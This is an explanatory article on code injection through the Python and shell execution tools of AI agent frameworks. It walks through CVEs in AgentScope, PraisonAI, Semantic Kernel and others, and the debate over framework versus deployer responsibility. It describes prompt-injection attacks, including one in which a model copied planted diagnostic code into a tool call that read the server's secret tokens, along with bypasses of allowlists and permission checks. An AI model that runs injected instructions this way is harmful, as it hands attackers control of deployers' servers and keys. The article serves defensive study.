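# Code injection through the execution tools of AI agents, and the controls that limit it

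## How a chat message becomes a running program

An AI agent is a program that connects a language model to tools, which are functions that search the web, read files, query a database or send mail. Most developers use an agent framework instead of writing the connecting code themselves. The framework is a software library or server that passes messages to the model and calls the functions the model selects. Many frameworks include execution helpers, which are ready-made functions that run Python code or shell commands the model has written. With such a helper, a model can analyse a spreadsheet or repair a program instead of describing how to do it.

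The same helpers open a route for code injection, in which an attacker gets a program to run the attacker's text as its own code. An attacker who does this with only network access to the machine has achieved remote code execution (RCE). The deployer, meaning the person or organisation that built the agent and put it into use, may then lose control of the server. Researchers have found flaws of this kind in several frameworks, including LangChain, Microsoft's Semantic Kernel and AgentScope. Proposed remedies variously place the boundary with the deployer or the framework, at the login, in a check on the code, in an isolated runtime, or in narrow permissions.

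### The agent loop

A language model produces only text, and other software acts on it. Anthropic's developer guide *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own." Suppose a user asks an agent with a calculator tool how many bottles there are in 12 crates of 48.

1. The request arrives at the server. The framework sends it to the model with a list of tools, giving each tool's name, purpose and expected arguments. The model does not receive the code of the tools.
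2. The model returns a structured block of text that contains a tool name, `calculate`, and an argument, `12 * 48`.
3. The framework reads the block, finds the function with that name and calls it with that argument.
4. The framework adds the function's result, 576, to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model.
5. The model either names another tool, and the cycle repeats, or writes an answer for the user.

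The danger lies in step 3. Ordinary program code calls the function with whatever rights the server has, and the function receives only a string, with no record of who originally wrote it. The basic loop doesn't require a human to look at the argument before the function runs.

Whose machine runs the code also matters. Anthropic runs its code-execution tool on its own servers, but for its shell tool it publishes only the description, and the customer's application has to run the commands. The two tools look much alike to the model, but a malicious command runs on Anthropic's servers with the first and wherever the customer's application executes it with the second.

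### Three ways to run text

A helper that receives Python code can run it inside the server process with the built-in functions `eval` and `exec`. `eval` takes a single expression and returns its value, while `exec` runs statements, including whole programs. According to the Python documentation, both run the code in the caller's scope unless they are given a separate set of names. The code can therefore use the server's variables, its open database connections and any keys loaded into memory. It also runs under the server's user account, with the same access to files and the network. OpenMV's *Dynamic code*, a guide to a version of Python for small devices, gives the rule of thumb that the input can do "anything the calling script could do".

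The helper can instead start a new Python process and give it the code. The code then can't directly access the server's variables, and by default the new process doesn't inherit the server's open files and connections. But it normally runs under the same user account, so it can read and write the same files and reach the same network. It also receives a copy of the server's environment variables, the named settings in which deployers commonly store passwords and keys for paid services. The Python documentation's *subprocess* page describes options that change the user account or replace the environment variables, but a developer has to set them. A time limit kills a process that runs too long, but the code can read a key before the limit is reached.

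The third way is to hand a command string to a shell, the program that interprets typed commands on most servers. The new process inherits what any other child process would, but the shell also treats certain characters as instructions to join commands, redirect output or insert the value of an environment variable. Python calls a shell only if the developer asks for one, and otherwise passes these characters through as plain text. According to the Python documentation, an application that uses a shell is responsible for quoting them properly. Quoting protects a program that inserts an untrusted file name into a fixed command, but it doesn't protect an execution helper that lets the model write the whole command, because no part of that command is fixed.

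### Why the model's output counts as the attacker's input

The shortest way to write the calculator is to have `calculate` pass its argument straight to `eval`. Real Python, a tutorial site, lists evaluating arithmetic typed by users among the common uses of `eval`, with a warning that it is insecure. The tool returns 576 for `12 * 48`. It also returns 7 for `len("bottles")`, which counts letters rather than doing arithmetic. The second result is harmless, but it shows that the tool is a Python interpreter with a description that mentions sums. It also accepts expressions that open files or start other programs.

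Suppose a user asks the agent to calculate such a harmful expression and to copy it exactly. The model may refuse, but it may also comply, because the tool's description calls for copying an expression into the argument. An attacker can also rephrase the request until it works. The user's input then reaches `eval` through the model, even though the developer never wrote a line that passes it there.

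Python has a safe alternative to `eval`, `ast.literal_eval`, which accepts only literal values such as numbers, strings and lists. It would reject `12 * 48`, because a multiplication is not a literal. A safe calculator therefore needs a small parser that recognises only numbers and operators. Such a parser takes perhaps twenty lines of code, and people skip it to avoid the extra work.

LangChain, one of the most widely used frameworks, shipped a similar tool called LLMMathChain. *Agent Audit* (2026), a paper on a scanner for agent software, lists the tool's flaw as arbitrary code execution through `exec`. In May 2024, after reading a blog post on code injection caused by generative AI, a contributor, DanielRuf (2024), pointed out that Python's documentation still had no warning about unsafe use of `eval` and `exec`. The current documentation warns about both.

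A tool can contain an `eval` even if its name doesn't suggest it. In a May post on its framework Semantic Kernel, Microsoft (2026) described a demonstration agent that searched for hotels. The framework's default search filter pasted the city name supplied by the model into a line of Python and ran the line with `eval`, so a "city" containing code could start a program on the host. The framework checked the line first, but the researchers got past the check. Version 1.39.4 of the Python package fixed the flaw. Microsoft compares the mistake to the early web, when sites passed visitors' input directly into database queries, and advises developers to treat every tool argument the model can influence as coming from an attacker. That seems right even when the model works as intended, as it did here when it turned a sentence into an argument.

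### Direct requests and planted text

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) distinguishes it from jailbreaking, which usually means getting a model to break its safety policies. An injection doesn't have to request anything the model would refuse. For example, "Run this command and report the output" is an ordinary request to a coding assistant.

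In a direct injection, the attacker sends text straight to the agent through a chat window or a programming interface. If the agent has a tool that runs shell commands and answers anyone who connects, the attacker may only need to ask it to run a command.

In an indirect injection, the attacker plants text in something the agent will read later, such as a web page, PDF, email, support ticket or code repository. When the agent fetches the document, the framework adds its contents to the conversation, and the model may treat the planted text as an instruction. The attacker never contacts the server. The request that started the agent may have come from an authorized employee who asked only for a summary, so a control that checks the sender of a request will not detect the attack.

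### What an attacker needs

An attacker can cause harm remotely only if they can reach the agent, the model passes their text to a helper, and the resulting process has permissions the attacker can exploit.

Attackers can often reach an agent easily. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026), a source-code audit, cites earlier work that found tens of thousands of agent instances exposed online and open to remote code execution. Attackers can also reach agents with no public address by planting text that the agents read. In June, Microsoft (2026) described a flaw in AutoGen Studio, a tool for building agents, in which a web page that the agent opened could reach a privileged service over loopback, the network address by which programs on one machine talk to each other. An agent that browses the web brings untrusted pages onto the machine, which breaks developers' common assumption that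 only trusted software uses loopback. The developers fixed the flaw before the affected component reached a release on the Python Package Index, so people who installed the tool from there did not face this attack.

Passing the text along is the least predictable of the conditions, since it depends on the model, the wording and the available tools. How much damage follows depends on the authority of the process that runs the code. As Hashemi Natanzi and Tang observe, a string that is harmless in a sandboxed chatbot can be dangerous in an agent that can write to a database. Code in a process that can read only one temporary folder, holds no keys and has no network connection gives an intruder little more than computing time, but the same code in a process with the company's cloud password is a serious breach.

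The controls in dispute each act on one or more of these conditions:

- Authentication establishes who is making a request before the server acts on it.
- Authorization decides what an identified caller may do. A server can authenticate all its users and still let every one of them run shell commands.
- Isolation, or sandboxing, means running code where the operating system or a virtual machine limits the files, network and processes it can reach.
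- Least privilege is the principle that each part of a system should hold only the authority its task needs.
- A capability is an unforgeable reference that both names a resource and grants specific rights over it, such as permission to read one particular file. A program that works only through capabilities has no general right to open files by name.

### How security researchers record these flaws

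Much of the evidence about execution helpers comes from public vulnerability records. A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number identifies one publicly disclosed flaw. For example, CVE-2023-29374 identifies a flaw in LangChain's calculator. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024) require each record to name at least one affected product, state the type of vulnerability, describe it in prose and link to a public reference. Authorised organisations assign the numbers, and the supplier of the affected product often gets the first opportunity to do so. Anyone, including the supplier, can dispute a record, which may then carry a "disputed" tag with an explanation.

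Assigning a CVE number thus means judging that a vulnerability exists, which can be hard when a function's purpose is to run code. The CVE Program tells assigners that insecure default settings should count as vulnerabilities, but that well-documented changes an authorised user makes to those defaults should not. An execution helper that does nothing until a deployer adds it to an agent does not fit clearly into either category.

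The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) classifies types of mistake. Code injection, for example, is CWE-94 in any product. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates severity from 0 to 10. In its current versions, 7.0 to 8.9 is high and 9.0 or above is critical. *Vulnerability Metrics*, a page of the US National Vulnerability Database, states that CVSS "is not a measure of risk". The database's analysts have scored only a flaw's innate features, not how a particular organisation uses the product. Where a supplier withheld all detail, they assumed the worst and gave the flaw a 10.0. A critical score for a framework flaw therefore does not mean that every agent built on the framework is in critical danger.

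The scores have also become less uniform. NIST, the US standards agency that runs the database, reported that CVE submissions rose 263% between 2020 and 2025, and said it would add details only to records that meet certain criteria. In April, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that NIST would also stop routinely scoring flaws that the assigning organisation had already scored. For many newer flaws, the only score may therefore come from the company that made the product.

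*Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (Ma, Rong and colleagues, 2026) collected 2,888 vulnerabilities in 230 open-source AI components and had five researchers reconstruct how attacks on them work. Only 41 needed a language model somewhere in the chain. Most of the rest were familiar software errors that happened to be in AI projects. Twenty of the 41 involved running code or expressions the model had generated, by far the largest group, and 51.2% of all 41 were rated critical. The count is probably low, since the study excluded cases with insufficient evidence, and it covers only projects listed on one bug-bounty platform.

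Few academic papers study code injection through an agent's tools. Hossain, Hossain and Ansari (2026), in *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models*, reviewed 85 papers from 2023 to 2025 and found that 66% dealt with attacks on the model's input, such as prompt injection and jailbreaking. Four papers (4.7%) dealt with tool misuse, code injection or sandbox escape.

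## A worked case: AgentScope's Python and shell helpers

AgentScope is an open-source Python framework for building agents. Its 1.x versions included two execution helpers, `execute_python_code` and `execute_shell_command`, and a developer could add each to an agent with one line of code. CVE-2026-6603 identifies a code injection flaw in both. The case is a good example because the code is short and the whole route from a web request to a running program is public.

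In *Unsandboxed Code Execution Tools Enable Remote Code Execution via Prompt Injection*, YLChen-007 (2026) traced an outsider's message through AgentScope's source code and then attacked a test server built with the framework. The official CVE record, *modelscope agentscope _python.py execute_shell_command code injection* (2026), lists versions 1.0.0 to 1.0.18 as affected.

### From the request to the running program

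The test server was a short script that accepted chat messages over HTTP, the protocol web browsers use. Each message went through four steps:

1. The server took the text out of the request without asking who had sent it. It created an agent with both helpers, told the model that it was a helpful coding assistant, and passed on the text as the user's message.
2. The model replied with a tool call, which named a helper and supplied the code or command to run.
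3. A framework function, `Toolkit.call_tool_function`, combined the model's arguments with any values the developer had preset for the tool, and called the helper. It didn't inspect the arguments or ask anyone to confirm the call. The model's arguments came second in the combination, so under Python's rules they would replace preset values of the same name.
4. The helper ran the text.

`execute_python_code` saved the text as a file in a temporary folder, copied the server's environment variables, and started a new Python process to run the file. The temporary folder only held the script and did not restrict the process, which could read and write anywhere the server could. In YLChen-007's test, the process ran in the server's own working directory.

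`execute_shell_command` did even less than the Python helper. It passed the model's string to a shell, which inherited the server's environment because the code didn't specify a different one.

Both helpers ran the text in a new process, so it could not access the server's program variables. This gave little protection, because the new process still received the environment variables and any keys stored in them.

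### The missing controls

| Step | Missing control | What an attacker gained |
|---|---|---|
| Web request | A check on the caller's identity | Anyone who could reach the address could use the agent |
| Call to the helper | A check on the arguments | The helper accepted any code or command |
| Call to the helper | Confirmation by a person | Nobody saw the code before it ran |
| New process | Reduced privileges | The code ran under the server's user account |
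| New process | Network limits | The code could send data out or contact internal services |
| New process | A cleaned environment | The code could read the server's keys and passwords |

YLChen-007 wrote the script that left out the identity check. The other gaps were in AgentScope's own library, so every 1.x agent with these helpers had them unless its developer added safeguards. YLChen-007 argues that even a basic Docker container, which gives a program its own restricted view of the machine, or inspecting the code would have reduced the danger. People disagree about whether a framework is at fault for shipping a code-running tool without such protection.

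### The demonstration

On February 7, 2026, YLChen-007 ran the server with version 1.0.14, which was the latest at the time, and sent it a message from the same machine. The message presented a small Python program as an urgent diagnostic and told the model to run it. The harmless program collected the machine's name, the user account, the process number and the operating system, and wrote them to a file.

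The attack worked. The server's log showed that the model had copied the program exactly into a tool call, and the new process finished without an error. The file also showed that the code had run as root, the account with full control over a Linux system. This was because of the test setup, a Linux system running inside Windows on a laptop. A careful deployer would use a weaker account, but the helper did not reduce the rights it was given.

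YLChen-007 also injected code that read the environment variables, including authentication tokens for Git and VS Code, and wrote them to a second file. The note calls this exfiltration, but the code only copied the secrets to another place on the same machine. An attacker would have needed an outgoing connection to steal them, and the helper did not block such connections.

The test used one model, `deepseek-chat`, and YLChen-007 doesn't give the number of attempts, so the test shows that the attack can succeed but not how often. The published output includes a time and a folder name that the published program would not have printed, so YLChen-007 probably used a slightly different version. Neither point matters much, because an attacker can keep trying and the source code shows clearly what happens once the model complies.

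### How realistic the test server was

YLChen-007 wrote a new server script that combined parts of two official examples, and attacked that script rather than either example. The script took its tools from `react_agent`, which registers both helpers with an agent, and its web access from `planning_agent`, which shows how to make an agent available over HTTP.

Eric-f (2026), in *AgentScope <= 1.0.18 Code Injection (CWE-94)*, describes this setup as "following the official patterns". That is fair, although it leaves out that someone had to combine the patterns. The introductory guide to AgentScope Runtime, a companion package for hosting agents, includes an example agent server whose script imports `execute_python_code`. A developer who followed the project's own material could easily have ended up with a similar server.

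### Disclosure

YLChen-007 published the note, including the working attack, on March 11. On March 29 Eric-f submitted it to VulDB, a vulnerability database that can assign CVE numbers. The submission covered versions up to 1.0.18, four releases after the one in the demonstration. VulDB accepted it on April 19 and published the CVE record the next day, 40 days after the attack became public.

According to the CVE record, someone contacted the vendor early and got no response. The record doesn't specify who contacted AgentScope, when, or how, and YLChen-007's note doesn't mention any contact, so it is hard to tell whether the developers ignored a warning or never saw one.

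The record also names only `_python.py` as the affected file, while Eric-f's submission correctly places the shell helper in a separate file, `_shell.py`. A developer who fixed only the file named in the record would have left the shell helper unchanged.

There is no sign that criminals have used the flaw. In a note on the record, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) listed only a proof of concept, though it judged that attackers could automate the attack. In June, the vulnerability database GCVE (2026) showed an EPSS score of about 0.06%, a statistical forecast of the chance that attackers will exploit the flaw within 30 days. Such forecasts have little data to draw on when a flaw depends on how each deployer builds a server.

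### Why the severity scores differ

YLChen-007's ratings give the flaw a CVSS score of 9.8 (critical). VulDB gave it 7.3 (high), and NVD's *CVE-2026-6603 Detail* (2026) shows 5.5 (medium).

YLChen-007 and VulDB both assumed that an attacker could carry out the attack over a network, without an account, special conditions or any action by a victim. They disagreed about the damage. CVSS scores how badly an attack harms confidentiality (whether an attacker can read data), integrity (whether they can change it) and availability (whether they can stop the system from working). YLChen-007 rated the harm to all three as high, while VulDB rated it as low.

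In CVSS 3.1, the score for a flaw of this type is the sum of two parts, ease of attack and damage, rounded up. Damage adds 5.9 if all three of its ratings are high and 3.4 if all three are low. Ease of attack adds 3.9 in both cases, which gives totals of 9.8 and 7.3.

The 5.5 also comes from VulDB and rests on the same low ratings. VulDB scored the flaw again under the newer version 4.0, which gave 6.9, or 5.5 after an adjustment because only a proof of concept is known. NIST has not added its own assessment. The text of VulDB's entry describes the flaw as critical, despite the 7.3.

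VulDB doesn't explain its low ratings. CISA similarly called the technical impact "partial". The high ratings seem more accurate for the server in the demonstration, because an attacker who can run any program with all the server's rights can usually read its data, alter its files and shut it down. On a well-restricted server, the damage might be small.

An earlier flaw in AgentScope makes the low ratings look even stranger. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-253* (2026), an entry in a database of flaws in open-source software, concerns versions up to 0.0.6a3. A server component accepted data from the network and deserialized it, or turned it back into Python objects, with a library called dill. Data in dill's format can contain instructions that run during the conversion, so an attacker could take over the server by sending it crafted data. The attack involved no language model, so the attacker didn't have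 to persuade one to cooperate. That flaw received high ratings for all three kinds of damage and a score of 9.8. The two scores are 2.5 points apart, although both flaws let an attacker run code on the server.

### What AgentScope has changed

The vulnerability had no fix at first. In mid-May, GitLab's *CVE-2026-6603* (2026) still listed no solution, and Snyk's *Arbitrary Code Injection Affecting agentscope package, versions [0,]* (2026) listed no fixed version.

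AgentScope then released version 2.0.0 on May 25. According to its *Release notes* (2026), this version rebuilt the tools and added permission checks, a choice of execution environments, and an official HTTP service. The notes don't mention the CVE or either of the old helpers by name. AgentScope announced the changes as preparation for production use, so it is unclear whether the report of the flaw prompted any of them.

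AgentScope now checks every tool call and allows it, denies it, or asks the user. In the default mode, it first applies the developer's rules for when to deny a call and when to ask the user. It then checks whether a shell command only reads data, runs the tool's own safety check, and finally applies the rules for allowing calls. AgentScope's *Permission system* explains that common read-only commands run without asking the user, but a command that writes output to a file never counts as read-only.

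AgentScope would therefore normally ask the user before running a program like the one in the February demonstration. This helps if an honest user's agent has read a malicious web page, because the user can refuse. It helps much less if the user is the attacker and can approve the command. A developer can prevent this by writing rules that deny dangerous calls or by choosing a mode that denies every call that would otherwise need approval. A bypass mode skips the safety questions, but AgentScope recommends it only for a fully trusted sandbox.

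The checks have had errors. Until version 2.0.5, released on July 23, the framework classed some uses of the `find` command as read-only even though they could delete files or start other programs, so they could run without a confirmation prompt. Version 2.0.0 closed a loophole that had let agents write a file's path in a different way to reach `.env` files, where developers often store keys.

**Isolation.** Before the CVE, AgentScope already offered a sandbox in a separate package, AgentScope Runtime. According to the package's description, developers who had Docker or Kubernetes could use it to run Python code and shell commands in an isolated environment. The two helpers in the main package didn't use the sandbox.

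Version 2 brings this choice into the main package through "workspaces", which determine where an agent's tools run. AgentScope's *Overview* lists seven. Six are sandboxes, including Docker containers, Kubernetes and several cloud services. The seventh, `LocalWorkspace`, uses the host's file system, and its built-in tools run on the host, according to AgentScope. A developer who chooses `LocalWorkspace` gets the new permission checks but no isolation. The built-in shell and file tools did not support the Docker and E2B cloud workspaces until version 2.0.3, released on June 19.

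A sandbox also has to keep users apart. Until version 2.0.7, released on August 24, a bug put all of a deployment's scheduled sessions in the same workspace, so different users' agents shared files and settings even if the workspace was well isolated from the host.

**Access over the network.** The new HTTP service doesn't include a login system. AgentScope's *Agent Service* describes a placeholder that reads the user's identity from a request header, which the sender can set to any name. AgentScope warns developers to replace it before using the service in production. Every agent in the service has shell and file tools by default, and the first example in AgentScope's introduction to version 2 imports the shell tool, `Bash`. A developer who kept the placeholder, chose `LocalWorkspace` and turned on bypass mode would recreate most of the server that YLChen-007 attacked.

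**Older installations.** The newest release in the notes is 2.0.7, and the vulnerability databases list no repaired 1.x version. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2331* (2026) lists 1.0.18 as the last affected version, so the obvious remedy is to upgrade to version 2. Upgrading takes more work than an ordinary security update because version 2 changed most of the framework's main parts. Version 2.0.0 also temporarily removed the modules for document retrieval, speech and real-time use. Speech returned in 2.0.2 and document retrieval in 2.0.3, so some developers had a reason to stay on the vulnerable version for a few weeks after its replacement came out.

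## Whose job it is to secure an execution tool, the deployer's or the framework's

AgentScope's two helpers ran whatever code they received, as their names indicated. One view is that the framework worked correctly and the fault lay with whoever put it on a network without a login. Another is that a framework shouldn't offer an unprotected command runner that one line of code can connect to a chat box. Maintainers of several projects have written the first view into their security policies, while many of the researchers who report flaws to them blame the framework.

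### The case for the deployer

Anyscale, the company behind Ray, argued most directly that security is the deployer's job. Ray is an open-source system that spreads Python programs across many machines. In November 2023 researchers published five flaws in it. One of them, CVE-2023-48022, let anyone who could reach Ray's interface for submitting jobs run a program without logging in. Anyscale's *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023) replied that running code remotely is Ray's core purpose and that the missing login was neither a vulnerability nor a bug.

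Anyscale illustrated this with another of the five flaws, which it fixed. The flaw let a malformed web request run code through Ray's dashboard, but anyone who could send that request could also send an ordinary one to run the same code, so the attacker gained nothing. On this view, a vulnerability has to give someone a power they didn't already have, and a Ray cluster's security boundary lies outside the cluster, at the network controls that decide who can connect. Anyscale had not added a login because it feared that users would trust the login and neglect the network.

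LangChain applies similar reasoning in its current rules for reporting flaws. It considers a framework to be behaving as expected when it runs a developer's code as designed. Prompt injection counts only if it is used to exploit a flaw in the framework's code. LangChain also excludes flaws that appear only in non-default configurations, and everything in its templates, examples and demos. Under these rules, AgentScope's helpers would probably not have qualified as vulnerable.

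A library's author also can't know where it will run. A shell tool that is reasonable in a throwaway container on a student's laptop would be reckless on a bank's server. LangChain's *Security policy* therefore tells developers to fit permissions to the application, for example by using read-only database credentials or limiting access to a single directory. It advises them to assume that a model may do anything its credentials allow, including deleting data. Only the developer knows which credentials the model has. Langflow, a visual tool for building agents, likewise tells users that isolation is their responsibility.

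The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting models to external tool servers, take the same position on local servers. In MCP's "stdio" mode, an application starts a tool server as another program on the same machine. According to MCP's *Security Policy*, this arrangement is not a sandbox. A malicious server can run code without exploiting a flaw, because the user has already started it. Deployers who give a server reduced privileges have to enforce that limit themselves. Patch Day Alert's *Anthropic's MCP gives every downstream app unauthenticated RCE* reports the security company ARMO's argument that starting such a server is no more dangerous than installing a package with `npm`.

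OpenClaw, an agent that people install on their own computers, goes furthest in leaving security to the deployer. By default it runs shell commands on the host without asking anyone, which its *Security trust model* calls intentional. Each installation supports one operator or a team whose members trust each other. The project closes security reports that rely on prompt injection alone and don't bypass a permission rule, a login or a sandbox. It tells operators to assume that people can manipulate the model, and to decide first who may talk to the agent and where it may act.

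A broad definition of "vulnerability" also creates problems. A CVE prompts companies to look for a repaired version, but if the product works as intended, there may be nothing to repair. Maintainers also have to read every report. LangChain's reporting page shows 190 submissions, of which 25, or about 13%, were accepted. The others may include duplicates and unchecked reports from automated tools, which LangChain also rejects, as well as complaints about intended behaviour.

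### What happened to Ray

Ray is a rare case where we can see how well a documented warning works. Dark Reading's *Critical Vulns Found in Ray Open Source Framework for AI/ML Workloads* says the security firm Bishop Fox reported the flaws in Ray to Anyscale in August 2023. Wiz's *CVE-2023-48022* dates the first attacks to September, two months before Anyscale published its reply.

In March 2024, Censys' *Anyscale Ray Dashboard RCE vulnerability via API CVE-2023-48022* (2024) counted 315 affected machines on the internet and cited a finding by another company, Oligo, that attackers had compromised thousands of Ray servers. Positive Technologies' *Anyscale · Anyscale Ray · CVE-2023-48022* describes a campaign that built a self-spreading network of hijacked machines, and reports more than 230,000 exposed servers, not all of which were necessarily compromised.

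The owners of these servers had put Ray where Anyscale told them not to. That was their mistake, but if a warning is the main protection, it matters how many people follow it, and thousands seem not to have. The attackers needed no language model, so the episode is evidence about warnings and defaults, not prompt injection.

Anyscale still disputes the CVE, although it promised in 2023 to add a login as an extra layer of defence. According to NVD's *CVE-2023-48022 Detail* (2023), deployers using version 2.52.0 or later can choose whether to require a token, a secret string that a program sends to identify itself. The feature had arrived by December 2025, when the record last changed.

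### The case for the framework

People often learn a framework by running its examples. PraisonAI, a framework for teams of agents, published an example server for A2A, a protocol through which agents send each other tasks. CVE-2026-47391 concerns this server. OSV's *PraisonAI's unauthenticated A2A official example can reach real LLM-driven `eval()` tool execution* (2026) describes three choices that were dangerous together:

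- The server didn't require a token from callers.
- It listened on the address 0.0.0.0, which accepts connections from every network the machine is attached to, instead of only from loopback.
- It gave the model a calculator that passed its argument to `eval`.

A stranger could therefore use the model to pass code to `eval`, which would run it inside the server process. The reporter tested this with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which called the calculator as asked, and the code wrote a harmless marker file. The test used the server's own request-handling code without opening a network port. The published log covers one successful run, so it doesn't show how often the model would comply.

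The report argues that this was more than a user's misconfiguration, and the source code supports this. The example's missing token and public address were also the framework's defaults, so a developer who wrote a new A2A server without changing those settings got both. Only the calculator was specific to the example. The example was also easy to misread, because it gave its web address as `localhost` while its last line opened the port to every network. PraisonAI kept a list of dangerous tools, but it matched tools by name, and `calculate` wasn't on the list.

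Even without the calculator, a stranger could use the open server to read other users' prompts and answers and to cancel their tasks. When the reporter configured a token, the server rejected requests to read tasks if the request had no token or the wrong one. A deployer is unlikely to have wanted the open version. The security company Rapid7 lists the flaw with a severity score of 9.8 and version 4.6.40 as the fix.

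The same record also partly supports the complaint that CVEs mislead. The reporter claimed the full attack only for the example and servers like it, in versions that include the A2A endpoint, but the list of affected versions goes back to 0.0.1. A company that uses PraisonAI but has never started an A2A server may still receive a critical alert.

INCIBE's *CVE-2026-37003* (2026), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, covers versions of the Agno framework up to 2.5.8. Agno's PythonTools and ShellTools passed text written by the model directly to functions that run Python code, Python files and system commands. An attacker could plant instructions in a web page or document that the agent would read. The entry mentions no open port or careless example. The tools were operating normally while untrusted text was in the conversation.

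INCIBE describes the problem as a failure to sanitize the arguments. This is an odd diagnosis for a tool meant to run arbitrary Python, because the whole argument is code. If the alternative to sanitizing is to delete the tool, "vulnerability" seems a poor word for the problem.

Yet by Anyscale's own test, "it works as designed" is a good answer when the operator gives the instructions but a poor one when they come from a document. A person who could reach Ray's dashboard already had the power to run code. The author of a web page has no such power over a server that reads the page, and gains it only because an agent connects the two. Policies that leave security to the deployer must therefore also rely on the claim, which LangChain makes openly, that frameworks aren't built to protect against a manipulated model.

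OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* makes the largest claims about the scale of exposure. OX found applications that let someone other than the operator supply the command that starts a local MCP server. In some, a stranger could enter the command through a web interface. In the code editor Windsurf, planted text could trigger the attack without the user doing anything. OX ran commands on six live platforms. It blames Anthropic's official MCP software libraries, which start whatever command the application gives them, and argues that one change there would protect every application built on them. According to OX, Anthropic declined to make the change, called the behaviour expected and said that cleaning the input was the developer's job.

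The argument about malicious servers doesn't address OX's web-interface cases, where the application and its usual servers may both be trustworthy and the harm comes from a third party who controls the launch command. Anthropic's point about input does address them, if developers can be relied on to sanitize it.

OX estimates that up to 200,000 installations are vulnerable. Patch Day Alert treats OX's totals as unverified and notes that automated systems inflate download counts. OX's table of ten affected products is firmer evidence. It marks only three as patched, as one might expect when every project has to find and fix the same problem separately.

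The table also shows a weakness in one of OX's suggested remedies, that the libraries permit only commands on an allowlist. One of the ten products, Upsonic, already had an allowlist, and OX got past it through the arguments of permitted commands. OX also proposed a "dangerous mode" that developers would have to switch on before launching a command with changeable arguments, according to flyingpenguin's blog post *Ox Security Report*. This wouldn't block attacks on applications with the mode switched on, but no developer would take that risk by accident.

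A platform can change its defaults quickly. Ruflo is an open-source platform for running groups of coding agents. SC Media's *Maximum severity vulnerability in Ruflo AI platform allows memory tampering* (2026) reports that CVE-2026-59726, which has the maximum severity score of 10, let attackers who had not logged in run code, steal keys for paid AI services, read conversations and alter the agents' stored memory. Noma Security disclosed the flaw on June 30, and within 24 hours Ruflo released a version that started in a locked-down configuration.

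A project that can do this in a day could presumably have done it before the first release, when it would have been much less trouble for users. Upgrading doesn't undo tampering. An altered memory can keep influencing an agent's answers after the fix, so SC Media advised owners to replace their keys, check the memory and rebuild their containers from a clean copy.

### How often the pattern recurs

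Vulnerability records suggest that the pattern is uncommon but serious. The 41 flaws that Ma and colleagues found to need a model made up 1.4% of their collection, and an earlier dataset they cite had 11 such flaws among 1,229. Another 75 flaws in their collection were related to language models, but the attacks didn't depend on the model's behavior.

These rates are a poor measure of how many agents are exposed, because a project's policy affects which flaws are recorded. If maintainers close every report that relies on prompt injection alone, fewer of those flaws will receive a CVE number, and the count will be low however many servers are at risk. The severity figures are also uncertain, because Ma and colleagues give two different sets of numbers for how much more often the 41 flaws were critical than other flaws. Severity scores are a weak basis for such comparisons anyway, as the disagreement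 over AgentScope's flaw showed.

Their repair experiment is more directly relevant to what a framework can be expected to fix. They tested five automated repair programs on the flaws, each with four different models. The programs' first-attempt success rate was on average 10.8% lower for flaws that involve a model than for other types. On average, 72.3% of the patches passed either the security tests or the tests of normal function, but not both. A framework's maintainers also have to fix a flaw without breaking a feature when both depend on the same line of code, although their knowledge of the software gives them an advantage over a repair program.

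*Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* examined OpenClaw, whose public repository carried 602 security advisories between January 31 and May 15, 2026, or nearly six a day. The researchers recovered usable source code for 446 of them. Twelve were critical and 134 high severity. The most common type was authorization bypass, with 77 cases, and 30 involved command injection. The total is high for a project that doesn't count prompt injection by itself. Even when a maintainer makes the operator responsible for prompt injection, the logins, permission rules and sandboxes that the operator relies on still have to work.

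The researchers also tested whether two scanning tools, Semgrep and CodeQL, could find such flaws. They wrote search rules from the 229 advisories published before April 1 and tried them on the 217 published later. With only general-purpose rules, Semgrep found 21.7% of the later flaws and CodeQL found 13.8%. Adding the new rules raised these figures to 66.8% and 75.1%. The scoring was generous, since a flaw counted as found if the tool flagged anything in a file that the developers later changed to fix it.

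The new rules did much worse on OpenClaw's current code. They produced 3,473 alerts with one tool and 3,756 with the other. The researchers checked 25 alerts from each tool and found three correct ones in each sample, a precision of 12%. They counted an alert as correct if the code matched the pattern the rule described, whether or not an attacker could exploit it. Precision across all the alerts may be lower, because the sample was spread across the different rules, and the rules that produced the most alerts had no correct ones in the sample. A maintainer would have to read at least eight alerts, on average, to find one worth pursuing.

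Neither study shows how often developers copy unsafe examples. *Agent Audit* lists calculator tools with an unprotected `eval` among the patterns its researchers found in production agent code, so PraisonAI's mistake wasn't unique. But the researchers didn't trace where the code came from, and they selected their 22 samples to test a scanner, so the samples can't be used to estimate how common the mistake is.

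### Who should pay for a safe default

LangChain and OX Security give deployers much the same advice, which is to use sandboxes and narrow permissions. They disagree about what should happen when a developer follows none of it.

Responsibility need not fall on the same party for every setting. If a framework listens only on loopback by default, a developer has to change one line of configuration to make it public. Requiring a token adds slightly more work. Isolation can require a container system, and it interferes with an assistant meant to work on the user's own files. OpenClaw's defaults reflect these differences. It accepts connections only from the same machine unless the operator changes the setting, and its audit command flags riskier choices, but its sandbox is off by default.

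When a protection is missing, software can either run without it or refuse to start. By default, OpenClaw runs commands in a sandbox if one is active and on the host otherwise. By contrast, the PraisonAI report recommends that a server with a public address and no token refuse to start unless the developer sets an option whose name states the danger. Refusing to start seems better for a network service, because the developer sees the problem at once and can still override the refusal, whereas someone whose command ran outside the sandbox may never notice.

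The argument that a library's makers can't know its setting is also stronger for LangChain than for OpenClaw. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* points out that a developer who imports LangChain writes the surrounding program and decides what privileges it has. OpenClaw is a complete program that runs with all the rights of the person who starts it. Its makers know the setting, at least in outline, so they have less reason to leave the choice of protections to the user.

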